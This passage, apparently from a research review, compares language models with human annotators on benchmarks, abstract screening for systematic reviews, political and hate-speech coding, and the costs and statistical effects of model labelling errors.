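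He also argued that few-shot success on dozens of benchmarks should carry over to other tasks of similar difficulty, because a model that sees only a few examples can't learn many tricks specific to one benchmark. RAFT's fairly high correlations with academic tests support this. The researcher replied that a few examples can't fully specify a task, so behaviour in unusual cases would depend on details of the prompt. HELM supports this reply. One prompt format gave Anthropic-LM 67.3% on NaturalQuestions but reduced BLOOM from about 60% to 8.5%.

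The researcher made an exception for benchmarks that closely match a business need, and suggested that BoolQ might be one because its questions come from real searches. BoolQ's correlation with RAFT was 0.85, but HellaSwag's was 0.84, even though its task, picking the right ending, has no obvious commercial use. A benchmark's resemblance to real work seems to have made little difference here, at least for ranking models.

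The objection about software is weaker for sorting a fixed collection of texts than for most office work. A journalist has to find sources, decide whom to trust and keep agreements with them, which is hard to reduce to inputs and outputs. A screener produces a column of labels that a person can check in a spreadsheet. Errors matter more when other programs use those labels automatically. If errors are independent, a five-step process succeeds about 95% of the time when each step is 99% accurate, but 59% of the time when each is 90% accurate.

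Some models lost marks on HELM Lite in 2023 for giving the right answer in the wrong format. A person might have accepted these answers, but a program that expected a particular format couldn't have used them. GPT-4 Turbo ranked below the older GPT-4 because it was worse at following instructions.

A review team has to defend its list of included studies whether a person or a model did the screening, and none of these benchmark results changes that. The team may want a person to check the model's rejections even if the model makes fewer mistakes than a human assistant. Trials on real labelling work can measure how many mistakes such a check would catch, but the team still has to decide how many mistakes it is willing to take responsibility for.

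## Language models compared with people on real labelling work

In a field trial, a model and people label the same texts from a real project, so there is no need to estimate the model's performance on that project from a benchmark score. Gilardi and colleagues ran an influential early trial in 2023, comparing ChatGPT with crowd workers. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's labels were closer than the crowd workers' to those of trained annotators, at about one-thirtieth of the cost.

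ChatGPT worked zero-shot. Many later trials have also given the model no examples, because current models can usually classify text from a page of criteria alone. These trials test whether a model can do the job but, unlike RAFT, they don't measure how well it learns from 50 examples.

### Screening papers for systematic reviews

Researchers have tested models on abstract screening more often than on any other stage of a review. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* explains why the task suits models. The texts are short and similar in form, and the criteria are already written down. A model that reads each abstract separately also can't shift its standards over time, as a person working through a long list may. Researchers usually report sensitivity (recall, the share of relevant papers that a screener accepts) and specificity (the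 share of irrelevant papers that it rejects).

*High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* (Sanghera, Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, 2025) compared three researchers and six models on the same 800 abstracts from 23 medical reviews. The prompts contained each review's title and criteria but no labelled examples. A paper counted as relevant if the published review had included it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat all three researchers on both measures, but its sensitivity was higher than the best researcher's by only about 12 of the 271 relevant papers, which could be chance. GPT-4o found about 37 more relevant papers than the best researcher but let through 55 irrelevant ones, compared with that researcher's 24.

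otto-SR, a system for automating reviews, did better in a much larger test. The project's website, otto-SR (2025), names GPT-4.1 as the screening model. According to *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, its developers compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 papers from five reviews. The system missed about three relevant papers in 100 and the people missed about 18, while specificity was almost the same.

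*Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig, 2026) is the closest test of whether a model reaches the level of human assistants. The review covered the social meaning of gaze, so screeners had to judge how a study treated eye contact, not just whether it mentioned it. Four trained psychology students split 1,131 papers between them, and the review's lead screened the full set alone. GPT-5.4 used a prompt based on the human screeners' manual, with no labelled examples.

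| Trial | Screener | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanghera and colleagues | Three researchers | 72.0–77.5% | 95.5–96.4% |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| | GPT-4o | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* | Graduate-level researchers | 81.7% | 98.1% |
| | otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% |
| Figalová and colleagues | Four student assistants | 82.3% | About 62% |
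| | Review lead | 82.9% | About 67% |
| | GPT-5.4 | 82.6% | About 63% |

The specificities in the gaze trial, calculated here from its F1 scores, are low mainly because the lead read in full only papers that at least one of four screeners had kept. The scores therefore exclude papers that all four rejected, most of which were probably irrelevant. They also exclude any relevant papers that all four missed, so the true sensitivities may be lower. The lead also made the final decisions, which may have favoured her own screening. Neither problem gives GPT-5.4 an obvious advantage over the assistants. Compared with one trained student screening each paper, it had reached human assistant level on this job by March 2026.

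### Results that vary with the review and the standard

Models do much worse on some reviews than on others. *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (Godhwani and Benrimoh, 2025) tested models on two reviews and found poor sensitivity in one. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, Llama 3.3 found 67.5% of the relevant papers and Llama 4 Scout found 80%. Looareesuwan and colleagues had better results with Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose sensitivity ranged from about 90% to 100% across five reviews.

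A model fine-tuned for one particular review can still miss relevant papers. In *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026), a fine-tuned model would have spared people from reading more than 86% of the irrelevant papers, but it missed 8.8% of the papers that belonged in the review. A person screening alone may miss more. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a plan for a future review, cites earlier research in which a single human screener missed about 13%.

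Sensitivity also depends on which human decisions count as correct. *Development and evaluation of prompts for a large language model* tested GPT-4o on a continually updated review. GPT-4o found every study included in the final review, but in one batch it found only 58% of the papers that people had kept after reading the abstracts. People tend to keep doubtful papers at that stage and discard them later, so a model can disagree with many of their early decisions without harming the review.

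A prompt without examples can still depend on a lot of labelled data. The researchers in that trial used 1,045 screened records to develop their prompt. Sanghera and colleagues tried six prompts on the 800 abstracts and reported each model's best results on the same abstracts, which probably raised the scores a little. Looareesuwan and colleagues refined their prompts on only five studies. RAFT's rules would have allowed five labelled texts but not 800 or 1,045.

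Precision also falls when relevant papers are rare. About a third of Sanghera and colleagues' 800 abstracts were relevant, compared with 0.2% of the 119,695 papers in the full searches. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet made errors at the same rates on the full set as on the 800 abstracts, it would keep about 222 relevant papers and 4,060 irrelevant ones, a precision of 5%. The models that Sanghera and colleagues ran on the full set had a precision between 0.4% and 9.6%. A person would still have far fewer papers to read than without a model.

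A sensible-looking safety check can also fail when relevant papers are rare. The plan for the humanitarian review lets a model start screening once it agrees with human reviewers on at least 98% of a random batch of 300 abstracts. In more than half of the medical reviews that Borah and colleagues examined, a model that rejected every paper would be expected to pass this check.

### Why a second run does not replace a second person

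Having a second person screen every paper helps because people miss different papers. In the gaze trial, the lead missed 54 of the 316 papers known to be relevant, and the assistants missed 56. They missed six of the same papers, fewer than the nine or ten expected if their errors were independent.

Figalová and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same prompt and files. The two runs had almost identical overall scores but labelled 94 papers differently, 29 of them relevant. Both runs missed another 40 relevant papers.

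| Pair of screeners | Relevant papers found, of 316 | Papers kept for full reading, of 1,131 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead and assistants | 310 | 647 |
| Lead and GPT-5.4 | 307 | 648 |
| Assistants and GPT-5.4 | 296 | 648 |
| GPT-5.4, two runs | 276 | 548 |

GPT-5.4 was therefore nearly as useful to the lead as the assistants were, but a second run was a poor substitute for a person. This supports using a model as the second reviewer, as Looareesuwan and colleagues proposed.

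The way the researchers submitted the papers mattered more than the difference between GPT-5.4 and the assistants. Sensitivity was 82.6% when they used files of about 100 papers, but 66.8% when they uploaded all 1,131 at once. They didn't vary file size alone, so they couldn't be sure it caused the drop. But a team that copied only the choice of model from a published trial could easily get much worse results than the trial reported.

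### Coding political texts

Political scientists often need to know whether a speech or news article contains a particular theme, such as negative campaigning. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 such yes-or-no tasks from published studies, with 100 texts each. The three of them, all PhD students in political science or public policy, labelled every text separately. Thirteen models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the same texts using the same written rules, or codebook.

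The comparison uses Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when one label is rare. On four of the tasks, the human coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, but alpha was below 0.45 because nearly all the labels were "no".

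| Agreement (alpha) | Seven tasks with higher human agreement | Seven tasks with lower human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Human coders with one another | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Models with human coders, excluding Mistral 7B | 0.47–0.64 | 0.29–0.44 |

Apart from Mistral 7B, the oldest, the models agreed with the human coders about as well as the coders agreed with one another. They also had trouble with the same texts as the coders did. On the first group of tasks, models matched a coder's label 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

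Unclear rules caused some of the disagreement. For one task, deciding whether a text discusses an adversary's domestic politics, Nakamura and colleagues wrote a more precise codebook. Agreement among the people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached 0.54 to 0.64. Two of the weaker models did worse with the longer rules.

The 165 crowd workers in the same study agreed with the PhD students considerably less than the models did. So models have passed crowd workers on this kind of work and matched educated coders who had only the codebook to work from, which is a lower standard than matching a trained coding team. The three coders had no practice round and could not discuss difficult cases, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that training would probably have raised human agreement.

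### Hate speech

T-Few trailed RAFT's crowd workers most on hate speech. Hakimi and colleagues studied a similar task, detecting hostility towards immigrants in German-language TikTok comments on political parties' accounts. Six crowd workers labelled 5,000 comments between them. A domain expert relabelled 120 of these and agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3%, so the crowd's labels were a fairly good standard.

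The wording of the question strongly affected the results. When asked for a single judgement, GPT-5.2 tended to flag any comment that combined immigration with a negative tone, including criticism of policy. Hakimi and colleagues then split the question in two: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed these groups negatively. They had already made the same change for the crowd workers, who had often disagreed with one another on the single question. In the 5,000 comments, the crowd confirmed 49% of GPT-5.2's positive labels from the single question and 61% from the two-part version.

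To test whether GPT-5.2's labels were good enough to use, Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on them and four on crowd workers' labels, with one worker's label per comment. They scored each classifier against the crowd's majority label. With 3,800 training labels from either source, average macro F1 was 0.74 for the classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels and 0.73 for those trained on the crowd's. When trained on all 24,774 of GPT-5.2's labels, three of the four classifiers scored higher than their crowd-trained versions.

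GPT-5.2's labels were about as good as those of single crowd workers for training a classifier, and it could supply many more of them. But its errors were less evenly spread. Among comments about border control, the share it flagged was 49 percentage points higher than the share people flagged, so its labels would badly mislead a researcher studying that subject, even though they looked fine on average.

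Models do worse at judging quality. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared models' ratings of replies to hateful posts with experts' ratings. None of the 144 combinations of model, prompt and quality measure in each test exceeded "fair" agreement, conventionally a chance-corrected score of 0.21 to 0.40. Larger models and more elaborate prompts didn't change this. The best model was Qwen 2.5 72B, from 2024, so newer models may do better.

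### Medical and legal texts

The medical evidence comes mostly from published abstracts. *Optimal large language models to screen citations for systematic reviews* measured models' selections for five clinical questions against the papers that people had finally selected. GPT-4o had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 97%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had 94% and 80%.

None of these trials used patient notes or contracts, so success at screening medical abstracts is weak evidence that a model could replace a clinical coder or a lawyer's assistant. Authors write abstracts to be clear to other researchers, while patient notes are full of abbreviations and omissions, and the meaning of a contract clause can depend on a single defined term. On RAFT's legal tasks, the human comparison is still the one from 2022, which used crowd workers.

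### How labelling errors change research conclusions

Researchers usually label texts in order to count or compare them, and a model that is right about most texts can still give the wrong answer to the research question. Suppose a researcher compares 10,000 posts from each of two political parties, and 20% of each party's posts are really negative. If a model flags a share *r* of the negative posts and a share *f* of the others, and the true share of negative posts is *π*, the measured share is

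$$\pi r + (1-\pi) f$$

Suppose 20% of each party's posts are negative, and the model catches 95% of them for both parties. It also wrongly flags 2% of the first party's other posts and 7% of the second's, perhaps because the second party uses blunter language. The measured shares are then 20.6% and 24.6%. The model's overall accuracy is over 95%, but the researcher finds a difference of four percentage points that doesn't exist. That difference is nearly seven times its standard error, so it would easily pass a significance test. Labelling more posts would shrink the standard error but wouldn't remove the false difference.

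Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often the choice of model, prompt or settings leads to a wrong research conclusion. They call this "LLM hacking", whether or not the researcher intended it. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science studies, mostly zero-shot. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the models' labels and with human ones, and checked whether both led to the same conclusion.

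GPT-4o's labels produced a significant difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show one, GPT-4o's labels showed none 32% of the time and a difference in the opposite direction 4% of the time. With the two kinds of case weighted equally, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was 31%. The risk was 53% for randomly assigned labels and close to that for the smallest models.

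Accuracy gave only limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some models had an F1 score of 0.93 and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Passing a statistical test for replacing human annotators did not guarantee sound conclusions either. The risk was highest for results close to the significance threshold, where false positives approached 70%.

That last result suggests a reason to treat the 31% with some caution. Near the threshold, changing a few labels can change the conclusion, and a second human team would also label a few items differently. Baumann and colleagues treated the human labels as free of error, so their main figure doesn't show how much worse a model is than a second human team. The models they tested are also from 2024 and 2025. More capable models had a lower risk, though the gains became smaller as models grew.

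Language models also make it easy to manipulate results deliberately. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant result. Someone who wanted a particular finding could try a few dozen combinations in an afternoon and report only one. Hiring new crowds of people until one gave the desired answer would be slow and expensive.

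In systematic reviews, different screening can change the medical conclusion. The otto-SR developers used their system to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews. After two people had checked the system's output, results became statistically significant in two reviews and lost significance in one. The model's labels probably improved the conclusions, because many of the extra studies had been missed by people or had appeared since the original reviews.

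### Correcting the estimates with expert labels

A researcher can correct a biased count by having an expert label a small random sample. If $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for text *i* (1 for negative, 0 for not), $Y_i$ is the expert's, *N* is the number of texts and *S* is a random sample of *n* of them, the corrected share is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in S}(Y_i - \hat{Y}_i)$$

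The first part is the model's count, and the second is its average error in the sample. In the example, an expert who checked 200 of the second party's posts would typically find about 11 wrongly flagged and two missed. The correction is (2 − 11)/200, or −4.5 points, which brings 24.6% down to 20.1%. The sample must be random, because checking only posts that are difficult for the model would make the correction too large.

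The model's labels are still useful, because the corrected share has a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the expert's 200 labels alone. But the correction adds uncertainty, and with 200 checks for each party, a comparison would miss a real difference of four points about half the time.

Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off with more advanced versions of this method, which also work for regressions. With 100 expert labels, one version cut the false positive rate to the intended 5%, while simply replacing some of the model's labels with the expert's left it at 30% or more. But the corrections raised the rate of missed effects by as much as 60 percentage points. On average, researchers who could get 1,000 expert labels did best by using only those labels, with an overall risk of about 20%.

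One reason may be that many of the tasks were hard for the models. With a true share of 20%, the simple correction beats the expert's labels alone only if the model mislabels fewer than roughly 16% of the texts. Average F1 in the study was as low as about 0.2 on the hardest tasks. A researcher can estimate the model's error rate from the expert sample before deciding whether to use its labels.

Some texts have no single right label, even for an expert. For these, Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting a range. If 250 of 1,000 texts clearly contain a theme and another 100 could go either way, the share is between 25% and 35%. An easy way to find the doubtful texts is to look for those that several models label differently, though a person should still check a random sample of all the texts.

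### Cost and time per thousand labels

| Work, with date of prices or timing | Labeller | Cost per 1,000 labels | Time per 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, 2021 | Crowd workers | About $330 | About 22 hours |
| | GPT-3 | About $90 | – |
| TikTok comments, late 2025 | Crowd workers | About $51 | About 3 hours |
| | GPT-5.2 | About $1.10 | – |
| Gaze abstracts, March 2026 | Student assistants | – | 24 hours |
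| | Review lead | – | 17 hours |
| | GPT-5.4 | – | 66 minutes |

Only about 11 to 21 of GPT-5.4's 66 minutes required a person's attention. Hakimi and colleagues put the human cost of labelling the TikTok comments at $83 per thousand comments, but many comments had three or six labels. Dividing the total cost by all 8,150 labels gives $51 per thousand labels, and GPT-5.2 is still nearly 50 times cheaper than that. The fall from GPT-3's $90 to GPT-5.2's cost overstates the drop in prices, because the TikTok comments were much shorter than most RAFT texts.

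Sending texts in batches can reduce the cost further. With a 1,000-token codebook and 250-token texts, a model reads 1,250 tokens per text if the texts are sent singly, but 260 if they are sent in batches of 100. That is 79% fewer, close to the figure in the title of *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs* (2026). But very large batches may reduce sensitivity, which was 16 points lower with the much larger upload in the gaze trial.

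The time saved by labelling with a language model may not justify the errors. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening in medical meta-analyses* estimated that its prompts with the best F1 scores would save more than eight weeks of work but miss 28% of the relevant papers.

At these prices, checking the model costs more than running it. GPT-5.2 labelled all 25,974 TikTok comments for $28. The 1,200 comments that Hakimi and colleagues set aside for tuning and testing the classifiers needed 4,350 human labels, which cost about $220.
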